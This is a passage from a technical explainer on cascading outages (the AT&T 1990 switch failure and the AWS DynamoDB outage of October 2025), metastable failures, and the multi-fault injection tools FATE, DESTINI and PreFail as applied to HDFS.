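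BTW Media cautions that this explanation comes from later accounts and that AT&T's own account describes only the timing and the damaged data. However, Leonard (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, reproduces a message, dated four days after the outage, that already gives an `if` inside a `switch` statement as the cause. Burke's paper is less reliable on how the outage began. Burke writes that the New York switch reset after a routine test of its load, whereas Seese described faulty equipment. The code fits the mechanism AT&T described, but it is best read as a plausible reconstruction.

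A test that executed the first `break` would probably have exposed the mistake. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an application note for a tool that measures how much of a program its tests execute, argues that AT&T's testers can never have run that line. It adds that running the line would not have helped if nobody had examined the output. The note promotes a product, but its argument is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that running certain handlers once would have exposed the bugs in them. AT&T said that it had tested the update rigorously. But to reach this line, a test had to send two messages from a returning switch almost simultaneously, which testers who only checked a switch before and after a reset would not have done.

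### How far the AT&T outage spread

All 114 switches had the faulty software, and in the account that Neumann relayed, Seese said that the failure repeated itself in every one. AT&T wrote in a question-and-answer sheet for its staff that this was the first event to affect every switch in the network, though all of them "continued to function" (included in Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues, 1990, a collection of mailing-list messages). Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, wrote more cautiously that many of the 114 were essentially frozen. The switches need not all have been down at once.

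The network received 148 million call attempts that day and completed 83 million (56%). On a typical business day it received 110 million and completed 80 to 85 million. About 65 million attempts failed, compared with the usual 25 to 30 million, which include busy numbers and callers who change their minds. Many of the extra attempts were probably the same people redialling, so fewer than 65 million conversations were lost.

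The engineers' standard procedures did not work. They finally stabilised the network by reducing messages on the signalling network, which BTW Media describes as suspending traffic on its backup links. With fewer messages, two were less likely to arrive close together, so switches could finish updating their records undisturbed. AT&T later reproduced the problem in a laboratory and corrected the code.

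The AT&T outage is an example of a handler defect. The faulty code handled a neighbouring switch's return to service, so it did no harm until a neighbour had to reset. The second message, which arrived during recovery, was an ordinary telephone call rather than a new fault. After the first fault in New York, the outage could spread without any other equipment breaking, because each switch's reset created the conditions for the next.

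### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in the company's Northern Virginia region. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database on which customers and many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. Late on 19 October, DynamoDB's main DNS entry for the region became empty. Programs could no longer look up where to connect, although the database's machines had not broken.

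| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's DNS entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS entries, but new EC2 servers still cannot start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the EC2 server manager |
| 5:28 a.m. | The server manager has recovered, but network settings for new servers are backing up |
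| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects faulty health checks in the load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The event ends |

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half, so most of the outage happened after engineers had repaired the original problem.

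Two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. The DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers (machines that spread requests over many others) each entry should point to. The DNS Enactor applies these plans. For safety, three Enactors run independently in different locations. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. The Enactor then updates the entries one at a time, retrying whenever another Enactor blocks it.

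That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several entries. AWS does not explain the delay. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing new plans, and a second Enactor picked up one of the latest:

| Slow Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|
| Checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, which is true | |
| Works through the entries, with delays and retries | Applies a much newer plan to every entry |
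| Reaches DynamoDB's main entry and overwrites the newer plan with its own | Starts deleting plans that are many generations old |
| | Deletes the slow Enactor's plan, which is now in use |

Deleting the plan removed every address from the entry. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

This is a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the old plan reached DynamoDB's entry. Repeating the check as part of each update would have prevented the overwrite. The defect was in how the Enactor handled a blocked update. It kept retrying without checking again whether the update was still needed, so the bug stayed dormant until something delayed an Enactor long enough.

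### Why EC2 stayed overloaded

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, which run on physical servers in Amazon's data centres. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers, which Amazon calls "droplets". It holds a lease on each one, which it must renew by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB and began to fail at 11:48 p.m. The leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

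When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. The manager requeued each failed attempt, which added to its work and caused more timeouts. It was fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse."

Engineers had no established procedure for this and were wary of making things worse. After trying several other measures, they began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, which allowed the manager to complete renewals before they timed out. By 5:28 a.m. it held a lease on every server in the region.

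### Metastable failure

The manager's collapse fits a pattern that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named metastable failure. The paper describes such failures as severe outliers that are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines them more formally. A trigger, such as a surge of requests or the loss of some machines, pushes the load on a system above its capacity. The overload then starts a feedback loop, called a sustaining effect, that keeps load above capacity after the trigger has gone. The most common sustaining effect is retrying, because requests that time out are sent again and add to the load.

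*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by AWS staff, describes a simulation of a server that can handle 10 requests per second, normally receives 5, and can hold 150 in a queue. A client that gets no reply within 5 seconds sends its request again, up to five times. After five minutes at the normal rate, the load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. Although the server has twice the capacity it needs for the normal load, it stays overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation.

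The server handles 10 requests per second, so a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, but clients wait only 5. By the time the server answers a request, the client has given up on it and sent another copy. If no attempt succeeds in time, each request goes out six times, so 5 new requests per second become 30, which is three times the server's capacity and keeps the queue full. When Isaacs and colleagues limited the queue to 35 requests, the server recovered from the same surge. The longest wait was then about 3.5 seconds, so the replies arrived in time and the retries tapered off.

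Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system will always recover once the trigger is gone:

C_stable = C_norm ÷ (w_L × w_C)

C_norm is the system's normal capacity. The number w_L is the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If retries are the only sustaining effect, w_C is 1 and w_L is the greatest number of times a client can send one request. For a server that handles 10 requests per second, this gives:

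| Retries allowed | Times each request can be sent | Always recovers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 per second |
| 1 | 2 | 5 per second |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 per second |
| 5 | 6 | 1.7 per second |
| No limit | No limit | No safe load |

If several layers of software retry independently, the number of attempts multiplies. With three layers that each try three times, one user request can become 27 requests at the bottom.

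A system above the threshold is vulnerable but will not necessarily fail. The simulated server with the short queue recovered at 5 requests per second, well above its threshold of 1.7. Huang and colleagues show that the outcome also depends on the trigger's size and duration, since a longer trigger gives the feedback more time to build up. The same was probably true of EC2. Its leases ran out gradually, so a shorter DynamoDB outage would have left fewer to renew. Operators knowingly run systems in the vulnerable range because staying below the threshold is expensive. With five retries, five-sixths of the server's capacity would go unused.

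The formula also explains why removing the trigger is not enough, since ordinary load can sustain the feedback once it has taken hold. Operators have to cut the load far below normal, add capacity, or change the rules that multiply the work, for example by allowing fewer retries. Amazon's engineers limited incoming work, and the restarts discarded the backlog that was causing the timeouts.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of those from the public reports, and operators reduced the load directly in over 55%. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Like Yuan and colleagues' sample, theirs leaves out the cases that systems handled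 without trouble.

Researchers disagree about whether a metastable failure has a bug behind it. Huang and colleagues say that its root cause is not a specific hardware failure or software bug, and that it emerges from design choices that work well in normal conditions. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that this describes the symptoms and leaves out the cause. They locate a fault in how the parts interact. Each part reacts to a disturbance in a way meant to stabilise itself, but the reaction destabilises another part.

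Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main example is a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, while clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. If the wait grows beyond four steps, each request is sent at least twice, which makes at least 60 messages per step. The server then wastes capacity on copies of requests it has already answered. The usual remedy is to turn away some clients. The researchers find that making clients wait longer after each failed attempt also works. Keeping retries in a separate queue and handling new requests first works better, because it avoids the longer waits. Both of their remedies change the design without changing the normal load, which supports their view that the design was at fault.

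Their definition also covers failures without an overload, such as one at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. By this wider definition, the AT&T outage was metastable too. The trigger in New York was over within seconds, but for nine hours switches kept resetting to protect themselves and disturbing their neighbours. The outage fits Huang and colleagues' definition less well, because the timing of messages, rather than a lack of capacity, caused the resets. It also involved an identifiable bug, and removing the December software fixed the problem.

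### The rest of the morning at AWS

The recovery of EC2's server manager caused the next problem. Every new virtual server needs network settings before it can communicate, and a program called Network Manager distributes them. The long delay had left Network Manager with a large backlog. From 6:21 a.m. it fell noticeably behind, so new servers started without a working network connection.

This in turn disrupted the health checks of Network Load Balancer, the AWS service that distributes incoming connections. The service put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines were healthy. A failed check removed a machine from DNS, and the next successful one put it back. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole locations out of service,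 leaving some applications with too few machines for their traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the failover, which brought all the healthy machines back into service.

The feedback in the health checks resembles a metastable failure. But engineers intervened an hour before Network Manager caught up at 10:36 a.m., so nobody can tell whether the checks would have stabilized on their own once the original cause was gone.

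Automatic recovery made matters worse in Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data. Redshift's machines need login credentials that expire unless renewed. When the credentials expired, the automation tried to replace the machines with new EC2 servers but could not get any. Without replacements, the affected databases stayed unavailable. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly fourteen hours after the main event ended.

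In another case, an error handler never ran because it covered only missing responses. The AWS Support Center had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass a service holding account data if that service did not respond. Instead, the service returned invalid data, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers.

Whether the AWS outage also shows a fault during recovery depends on whether the system in question is all of AWS or a single service. For AWS as a whole, the account mentions no new outside fault after the one that slowed the Enactor. The race condition was a handler defect, and so, on Farahbakhsh and colleagues' view, was the server manager's way of renewing leases, which could not handle losing them all at once. EC2's launch system, however, was still recovering, with limits on incoming requests, when it was affected by delays in Network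 Manager, which was outside it. For the launch system, that was a fault during recovery, though it was a consequence of the first fault. A test that cut off DynamoDB from the launch system but kept Network Manager healthy would have missed it.

Amazon turned off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. Its other promised changes mostly concern the pace of recovery. Each load balancer will have a limit on how much capacity it can remove during a failover, and the systems that distribute network settings will accept less new work as their queues grow. For EC2, Amazon is adding tests that run the server manager's recovery procedure to its existing scale tests.

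## FATE and DESTINI: injecting several faults into one run

In 2011, Gunawi and colleagues presented two tools for testing how a system behaves when something else goes wrong during recovery, as later happened with EC2's launch system. FATE (Failure Testing Service) injects up to three faults into one run of a distributed system, and DESTINI (Declarative Testing Specifications) checks whether the system recovered correctly. The team used them mainly on HDFS, which Yuan and colleagues also studied. HDFS is a file system with a namenode and many datanodes.

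### Three reports out of 91

The team first read more than 1,300 HDFS issues filed between April 2006 and July 2010. Of these, 91 concerned recovery from hardware faults and had serious effects, such as lost or unavailable data. Excluding five tickets the team itself had filed, only three involved more than one fault, and those had mostly come up in live use rather than systematic testing.

Bugs that need several faults may be rare, in which case a special tool for them is hardly worth building. It is also possible that nobody had looked for them. Testers at the time mostly injected a few chosen faults, or several at random. Google's engineers found further problems when they tried random combinations of faults on Chubby, a service that coordinates programs on many machines. A bug that needs two faults is also harder to report, because the user has to work out from the logs that both events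 mattered.

Later counts suggest that such bugs were under-reported, though still a minority. Of the 103 crash-recovery bugs that Gao and colleagues collected from four other distributed systems, 27 needed at least two crashes, a far higher share than 3 in 91. Three crashes were enough for 99% of the 103. FATE helped to find 16 new bugs in HDFS, five of which needed several faults. Gunawi, Joshi and colleagues later raised the count to 8 out of 22 in a conference talk. FATE spent most of its time on combinations of faults, so FATE's shares probably overstate how common such bugs are. Even with that bias, most of the new bugs needed only one fault, which is a good reason to test single faults thoroughly before turning to pairs.

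### One write, two recoveries

To write a block of data, an HDFS client requests three datanodes from the namenode and links them into a pipeline. It then sends the data to the first datanode, which forwards it to the second, which forwards it to the third. If a datanode crashes during setup, the client has not sent any data yet, so it can request a new pipeline and start over. If a datanode crashes during the data transfer, the client drops it and continues with the remaining two. A background program called the replication monitor later creates the missing third copy.

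The same crash on the same machine therefore triggers different recovery code depending on when it happens, and the team found a bug in the recovery code for the data transfer. When the third datanode crashed, the second responded to the broken connection by also closing its connection to the first. The client wrongly identified the second datanode as the failed one and built a new pipeline from the first and the third. Since the third was dead, the client ended up with only the first.

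The write still succeeded, but the handler's defect left the block on one datanode instead of two. If that datanode had also crashed, HDFS would have had no valid copy of the block, even though the second datanode had worked all along. Users would have noticed a failure only if another fault had occurred during recovery.

### How FATE decides what to inject

FATE's injection points are the operations that read or write a disk or send or receive a message. Gunawi and colleagues chose them because hardware faults reach software as failed operations of this kind, and because they are the points at which a node changes its stored data or affects other machines. A thin layer of extra code between HDFS and Java's standard library intercepts each operation and records where it occurs:

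| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Function called | `OutputStream.flush()` |
| Place in the source code | `BlockRecv.java`, line 45 |
| Stack trace | The chain of calls that led to this point |
| Node | Node 2 |
| Sender and receiver | From Node 2 to Node 1 |
| Kind of message | Confirmation that the pipeline is set up |

FATE combines these fields with a fault to inject, such as a crash, to form a failure ID. It turns each failure ID into a single number (2849067135 in this example) so that it can easily record what it has tried. One line of code often serves several purposes, so without the last field, FATE might not distinguish a crash while a datanode is confirming the setup from a crash while it is confirming data, even though HDFS recovers from them differently. Developers have to write the code that recognises the kinds of message. FATE runs without this code, but covers fewer situations.

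There are six kinds of fault to choose from: a crash, a permanent disk fault, corrupted data on a disk, a temporary fault, and a network break that cuts off either one node or a whole rack of machines. A test proceeds as follows:

1. The tester supplies a workload, such as writing one file, and sets the maximum number of faults per run.
2. At each disk or network operation, the added layer sends a description to a separate program, the failure server, and waits for an answer.
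3. The server works out which faults could happen there and compares them with its history. If it finds a combination it has not tried, it tells the layer to inject the fault.
4. If the fault is a lasting one, such as a network break, the layer also makes later operations fail wherever the break would affect them.
5. The workload runs again and again until the server has nothing new to inject.

The server tracks operations as they happen, including those caused only by an earlier fault. In the shop, after making disk A fail, FATE would detect the write to disk B and could make that disk fail too. However, FATE can reach only the recovery code that the workload triggers, and the tester must still choose the workload, as Yuan and colleagues objected.

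### Too many combinations

By default, FATE uses brute force, trying every combination of faults it can find. One test on HDFS's append operation, which adds data to an existing file, injected only crashes at the datanodes' disk operations. With two faults per run, FATE found 45 failure IDs and 1,199 combinations, which took more than two hours to run. With three, there were 7,720 combinations.

Across all the workloads, and with more kinds of fault, FATE ran over 40,000 combinations of one, two or three faults in 80 hours. Someone then has to diagnose the failed runs. *Towards Automatically Checking Thousands of Failures with Micro-specifications*, an earlier paper on the same tools by Gunawi, Do and colleagues, reports 22,872 unsuccessful runs out of 41,332. The researchers later guessed that thousands of failed runs probably came from only tens of bugs. They therefore divided pairs of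 faults into two types, so that FATE could skip runs that would only repeat what an earlier run had shown.

### Dependent pairs

Two faults form a dependent pair if the injection point for the second appears only when FATE has injected the first, as with the failures of disk A and disk B in the shop. In an independent pair, the second injection point appears whether or not FATE injects the first fault, as when two datanodes store the same block at the same time.

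For dependent pairs, FATE starts with a full set of runs that contain one fault each and records which injection points appear afterwards. Gunawi and colleagues give an example with four possible first faults, A to D, and two injection points, E and F, that appear only during recovery:

| First fault | Injection points that appear afterwards | Pairs under brute force | Pairs FATE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
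| A | E | AE | AE |
| B | E | BE | |
| C | E and F | CE, CF | CE, CF |
| D | E and F | DE, DF | |

As far as FATE can observe, A and B lead to one recovery and C and D lead to another. FATE groups first faults by recovery and keeps one from each group, here A and C, which leaves three of the six pairs. It still tests E after both A and C, because the system is doing something different in each case and a fault at E might have different effects.

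The recording has to continue after the write or append finishes. For example, a failed write can leave an outdated copy of a block on a datanode, which the replication monitor removes later. FATE therefore restarts dead nodes, restores the network, has the datanodes report their blocks to the namenode, and waits until no background work remains. Two faults go into the same group only if everything recorded up to that point looks the same.

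### Independent pairs

The number of independent pairs depends on the number of injection points in the code, P, and the number of nodes running that code, N:

pairs = P² × N × (N − 1)

Two injection points on three nodes give 2² × 3 × 2 = 24 pairs. FATE reduces this number in two ways. Since the nodes run the same code, it tests each pair of injection points on only one pair of nodes, which leaves 2² = 4 pairs regardless of the number of nodes. It then groups injection points that lead to the same recovery, as it does for dependent pairs. In one real case, this grouping cut the number of points from 15 to 8 and the number of pairs from 225 to 64.

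Both shortcuts can miss bugs. FATE compares the operations it observes, not the data in each node's memory. Suppose B, unlike A, leaves a wrong number in memory that does harm only if a second fault occurs at E. FATE would test AE, skip BE and miss the bug. In their talk, Gunawi and colleagues listed this lack of information about the system's state as one of FATE's limitations.

The shortcut for identical nodes is also doubtful, because nodes that run the same code may play different roles. The failure ID records the node because HDFS may recover differently when a pipeline loses its first datanode than when it loses its last. Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their pruning is safe, and suggest brute force for developers who have the time. A later tool, PreFail, lets testers write their own pruning rules.

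### DESTINI and the definition of correct recovery

In the pipeline bug, the client received a confirmation and only the number of copies was wrong. To notice this, a tester needs a precise statement of the correct result, which after a fault depends on what broke and when. After an undisturbed write, three datanodes should hold the block. If one crashes during the data transfer, the other two should hold it. If one crashes during setup, the nodes of the new pipeline should hold it. DESTINI therefore monitors the messages and file operations in HDFS and receives a report of each fault from FATE.

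Testers write the rules in a form of Datalog, a language for stating how facts are related. In simplified form, the rule that caught the pipeline bug is:

```
incorrectNodes(Block, Node) :-
    blockComplete(Block),
    expectedNodes(Block, Node),
    NOT-IN actualNodes(Block, Node);
```

When the client marks a block as complete, this rule reports every node that should have a valid copy but does not. Other rules keep track of which nodes should have a copy and which do. The first list starts with the three nodes in the namenode's reply to the client, and a node is removed if it crashes during the data transfer. The second list is based on the files that datanodes create on their disks. In the pipeline bug, Nodes 1 and 2 should have had the block but only Node 1 did, so the rule reported Node 2.

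FATE had injected only one crash in that run. Without the rule, a tester would have needed a second crash to see any damage. With a good definition of correct recovery, testers can thus find a problem without injecting a second fault when the first has already made the system lose a spare copy.

The condition `blockComplete` delays the check until the write is finished, because a check during recovery could give a false alarm. Even a check at the end of the write can be too early to reveal a real bug. HDFS is supposed to spread the copies of a block over at least two racks, so that losing one rack does not make the block unavailable. If the network to the other racks is down, however, HDFS may temporarily put all three copies in one rack. FATE created this situation, and the check at the end of the write rightly found no error. FATE then restored the network and waited for the background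 work to finish, but the copies stayed in the same rack. The replication monitor counted three copies without checking their locations, so it took no action.

The correct state can even change from one step of a recovery to the next. The namenode keeps its list of files in an image file and records recent changes in a log. When it restarts, it merges the two into a new image. The first rule that Gunawi and colleagues wrote for this process detected that files were lost but did not show where they had gone, and the researchers spent a couple of hours searching. They then wrote rules stating which of the image and log files should contain the user's data at each step. Using these rules, they found that the namenode emptied the log before the new image had replaced the old one. If the namenode crashed between those two steps, the next restart merged the old image with an empty log, and the recent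 changes were lost.

The 74 checks that the team eventually wrote take about five lines each, compared with 12 to 53 lines in four earlier tools. But developers first have to write code that turns raw messages and file operations into events such as "block complete", which took 732 lines for HDFS. According to the earlier paper, the researchers mostly wrote rules after noticing a bug's external symptoms, to locate the bug more exactly. The number of rules therefore does not indicate how many unknown bugs a team would catch with rules written in advance. In their talk, Gunawi and colleagues also quote an objection that a formal specification "may be overkill for a protocol we plan to deprecate imminently".

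### What the pruning saved

To compare pruning with brute force, Gunawi and colleagues ran HDFS's write and append operations both ways, again with only crashes at the datanodes' disk operations:

| Operation | Faults per run | Runs, brute force | Runs, pruned | Failed runs, brute force | Failed runs, pruned | Bugs found either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 2 | 1,199 | 112 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
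| Append | 3 | 7,720 | 618 | 3,693 | 72 | 3 |
| Write | 2 | 524 | 49 | 120 | 27 | 2 |
| Write | 3 | 3,221 | 333 | 911 | 82 | 2 |

Pruning cut total testing time from 26 hours to 2.5 without losing a bug. It also left far fewer failed runs to investigate. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only five bugs in two operations of one system, so pruning might still miss bugs elsewhere.

The researchers compared pruning with brute force but not with choosing runs at random, the usual practice they wanted to improve on. How well random choice would have done depends on how many of the 116 failed append runs each of the three bugs caused, which the paper does not report. If a bug caused 50 of them, 112 runs picked at random from the 1,199 would have hit it more than 99% of the time. For a bug that caused 10 failed runs, the chance would be about 63%, and for a bug that caused only one, it would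 be 9%. Pruning therefore has the largest advantage over random choice for the rarest bugs.

Adding a third crash exposed no new bugs in these tests, but in the earlier tests some parts of HDFS's code ran only after three faults. The team also found a way to lose data that requires three faults of different kinds. The namenode keeps its records on three disks. When one disk returns a temporary write error, the namenode stops using it, so the records on it become outdated. If the namenode then crashes, it restarts by loading the records from the disk with the latest update time. No checksum protects the file that holds this time. If corruption makes the abandoned disk look like the newest, the namenode loads the old records and copies them over the good ones. The researchers concede that one could call this case rare, but point out that a similar corruption had occurred in practice.

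The team reported 16 new HDFS bugs in eight months of testing, and the developers confirmed all of them. Seven were design flaws, so fixing them meant changing a protocol. FATE could also recreate the faults behind 74 of the 91 older recovery issues. The researchers saw some runs fail on ZooKeeper and Cassandra but did not have time to investigate them all, so they reported no new bugs there.

### The trapped block

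One of the five bugs that needed several faults to trigger made a block permanently inaccessible even though a working datanode still held it. The block had copies on three datanodes, N1, N2 and N3, and should have survived the loss of any two.

| Event | Datanodes left in the pipeline |
|---|---|
| The client starts to append data to the block | N1, N2, N3 |
| N2 crashes | N1, N3 |
| N1 fails a check of its own copy | N3 |
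| N3 crashes | None |

N1 was adding the new data to its own copy while one of its threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) was passing the data on to N2. When N2 crashed, N1 reported an error to the client but left the thread running.

Before the client could continue with N1 and N3, the two had to agree on the block's length. Each was supposed to stop its writing thread and check that the length in memory matched the length of the file on its disk. N1 had written new data to disk but had not yet updated the length in memory, so the check failed. N1 raised an exception, and the new pipeline contained only N3. When N3 crashed too, the append failed. N1 was still running, but HDFS could no longer use its copy. The block was still "trapped", as Gunawi and colleagues put it, even after FATE ran all of HDFS's background repair procedures.

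N3 crashed during recovery, but by then a defect in the recovery code had already made HDFS drop N1, a healthy datanode. N2's crash alone was enough to trigger the defect. If N3 had survived, the append would have continued on N3, and a tester who checked only whether the append succeeded would have missed the defect. A rule like the one for the pipeline bug, which compares the surviving nodes with the nodes that hold a valid copy, should have reported N1 after the first crash.

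Do's *TruncateBlock does not update in-memory information correctly* describes a related bug, in which the second crash interrupted the recovery itself. A datanode crashed during an append and left the other two with copies of different lengths. One survivor took charge of the recovery and had the other shorten its copy from 1,024 bytes to 512. The second survivor shortened the file but kept the old length in memory. Then the datanode in charge crashed. The client asked the last survivor to start the recovery again, and that datanode rejected its own copy because the file's 512 bytes did not match the 1,024 still in memory after the first recovery.

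Another Apache ticket from the FATE team, *Generation Stamp mismatches, leading to failed append*, describes a recovery that stopped halfway. HDFS gives each block a version number, called a generation stamp, and increases it during recovery so that it can recognise outdated copies. After one datanode crashed, a second led the recovery, obtained a new stamp and had the third adopt it. The second datanode then crashed while updating its own copy. The client retried with the old stamp, which no longer matched, so the append failed. Even after the crashed datanodes restarted, all three copies were unusable. One did not match its checksum, one had lost its checksum file, and one had a newer stamp than the namenode had on record. The developers closed the ticket as "Won't Fix".

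### The order of events

FATE controls which operations fail, but not the order in which messages arrive or threads run. Even a brute-force search can therefore miss a bug that needs both a specific fault and a specific order of events.

In *UpdateBlock fails due to unmatched file length*, Do reported such a bug. A client is adding 16 bytes to a 16-byte block when the disk of the first datanode in the pipeline fails. The recovery requests the length of the copies on the other two datanodes. The new data has reached these datanodes but is not yet on their disks, so both report 16 bytes. The data then reaches the disks, and the copies grow to 32 bytes. The recovery tries to update them using the old length, and the update fails. If the data had reached the disks a moment earlier, both datanodes would have reported 32 bytes, so Do recommended adding a pause to their code to reproduce the bug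 reliably.

The AT&T outage depended on timing in a similar way. Gunawi and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from model checkers, tools that systematically explore the possible orders of events. But trying several orders for each combination of faults multiplies the number of runs, and there were already too many combinations. MODIST, a model checker that could inject several kinds of fault, chose at random when injecting more than one fault.

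## PreFail: choosing which combinations of faults to test

FATE let testers restrict the kinds of fault it injected, but its method of grouping similar runs was fixed. Testers who distrusted that method had to go back to brute force. *PREFAIL* (Joshi, Gunawi and Sen, 2011) describes a successor, PreFail, in which the tester writes the pruning rules. The engine just injects the faults on its list and records the operations that follow.

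The change was made because testers have different amounts of time. Joshi and colleagues suggest using coarse rules that leave few runs during coding, finer rules for nightly tests, and the most thorough rules before a major release.

### One more fault per round

PreFail works in rounds:

1. It runs the workload with no fault and records every injection point.
2. It lists the single faults that could occur at those points, and the tester's rules remove some of them.
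3. It runs the workload once for each remaining fault and records the injection points that appear after the fault.
4. It extends each sequence by one fault, at one of the points it has just recorded.
5. The rules prune the longer sequences, PreFail runs the ones that are left, and the process repeats up to a maximum number of faults.

Suppose a clean run has 10 injection points, crashes are the only kind of fault, and 12 points appear after each injected crash. Without pruning, there are 10 single crashes, 120 pairs and 1,440 triples. If the rules keep 15 of the 120 pairs, the next round of pruning starts with only 180 triples. Early pruning therefore saves the most time, but wrongly discarding a pair also discards every triple that begins with it.

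Runs in the same round are independent, so a tester with many machines can do them in parallel. PreFail also groups failed runs by the bug that probably caused them, since one bug can make hundreds of runs fail.

Some runs are redundant whatever the tester's rules. A crash erases a node's memory but leaves its files and the messages it has sent. Crashing a node just before it reads a file therefore leaves the same files and messages as crashing it just after, so PreFail injects crashes only before writes. According to Joshi and colleagues, such optimisations made testing 5 times more efficient on average, and up to 21 times. Skipping these runs could miss bugs, because other nodes keep working while one node reads, and some of the 103 crash-recovery bugs that Gao and colleagues studied in 2018 depend on the states of other nodes.

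### The recovery path

To judge whether two faults lead to the same recovery, PreFail needs a description of each recovery. It uses the injection points that appear only because of the fault:

recovery path = points in the run with the fault − points in the clean run

The minus sign means set difference, so the result is everything in the first set that is not in the second. In the online shop, a clean run contains a write to disk A and a confirmation to the customer. When disk A fails, the run contains the attempted write to disk A, a write to disk B and the confirmation. The recovery path is the write to disk B.

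This definition is simple to compute, and the tester does not need to know which code the programmers meant as recovery code. That would be hard to establish in a large system, because ordinary requests and recovery often call the same functions. However, a set does not record the order of operations or how often each one occurred. If the shop's handler tried disk A again, the second attempt would look like the first and the recovery path would be empty. The tester would have to include the attempt's number in the description to make the retry visible.

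Chance differences between runs cause the opposite problem. If a background task happens to write a file during the faulty run but not during the clean one, the subtraction counts that write as recovery. Several clean runs would reveal most such operations, though this is harder for a language-model agent, whose clean runs can differ considerably.

### Filter rules and cluster rules

Testers write two kinds of rule, each a short function in Python. A filter rule looks at one sequence of faults and decides whether to keep it. For example, a tester in a hurry might keep a sequence only if its last fault is at a line of code where no chosen sequence has yet ended:

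```
def keep(sequence):
    return sequence[-1].line not in lines_already_chosen
```

(In Python, `[-1]` means the last item in a list.)

A cluster rule compares two sequences and decides whether they are similar enough for one to stand in for both. PreFail then runs one sequence from each group. A tester could reproduce FATE's treatment of dependent pairs by grouping two sequences if they end with the same fault and everything before that fault led to the same recovery path:

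```
def same_group(s1, s2):
    return (s1[-1] == s2[-1] and
            recovery_path(s1[:-1]) == recovery_path(s2[:-1]))
```

(`[:-1]` means everything except the last item.)

In the earlier example with first faults A to D and recovery points E and F, the cluster rule leaves AE, CE and CF, the same three pairs as FATE. If E and F are on different lines, the filter rule leaves only two pairs, because it tests E after only one of the first faults. If that first fault is A, it would miss a bug that appears when a fault at E follows C but not when it follows A.

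### How much detail to compare

The result of a cluster rule depends on how it describes each injection point. The description can include all the details FATE records about the point, or only some. With less detail, more recoveries look alike and fall into the same group.

Each group needs its own tests with a second fault, so a coarse description, which produces fewer groups, requires fewer tests than a fine one. But grouping faults together assumes that the differences between them don't matter. For instance, a rule that ignores the node may group a crash of the first datanode in an HDFS write pipeline with a crash of the last, even though HDFS may recover from them differently. PreFail would then add a second fault to only one of the two recoveries and could miss a bug in the other.

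A tester can start with the coarse description and add detail later, but PreFail cannot determine when the description is detailed enough. If the combination chosen from a group exposes no bug, another combination in the same group still may.

### A crash that interrupts recovery

One of the HDFS append bugs described earlier shows why a tester would want the second round. The datanode leading a recovery crashed after the last surviving datanode had shortened its file, and the next recovery failed because the survivor still had the old length in memory. With only the first crash, HDFS would not have needed a second recovery, and a tester might have missed the bug. As with the HBase regions that stayed locked, the second crash had an external cause but did harm only because the recovery code had a defect.

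Gao and colleagues describe how ZooKeeper's developers made it safe for a node to crash between updates to two related files. ZooKeeper now creates a marker file before it starts writing and deletes the marker once all the files are up to date. If a node restarts and finds the marker, a crash must have interrupted the update, so the node rewrites the unfinished file.

Not every fix is as thorough. In MapReduce, a crash could come after the system had recorded a job but before it had stored the job's security token. After restarting, the system found the job but not the token, and failed to recover. The developers moved the two steps closer together, which made such a crash less likely but still possible. Of the 103 fixes in the study, 12 were incomplete, and 6 of those only made the bug rarer. Such a fix also makes the bug harder to find by crashing nodes at random moments, but a tester who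 injects a crash between the two steps will still find it.

### What PreFail found

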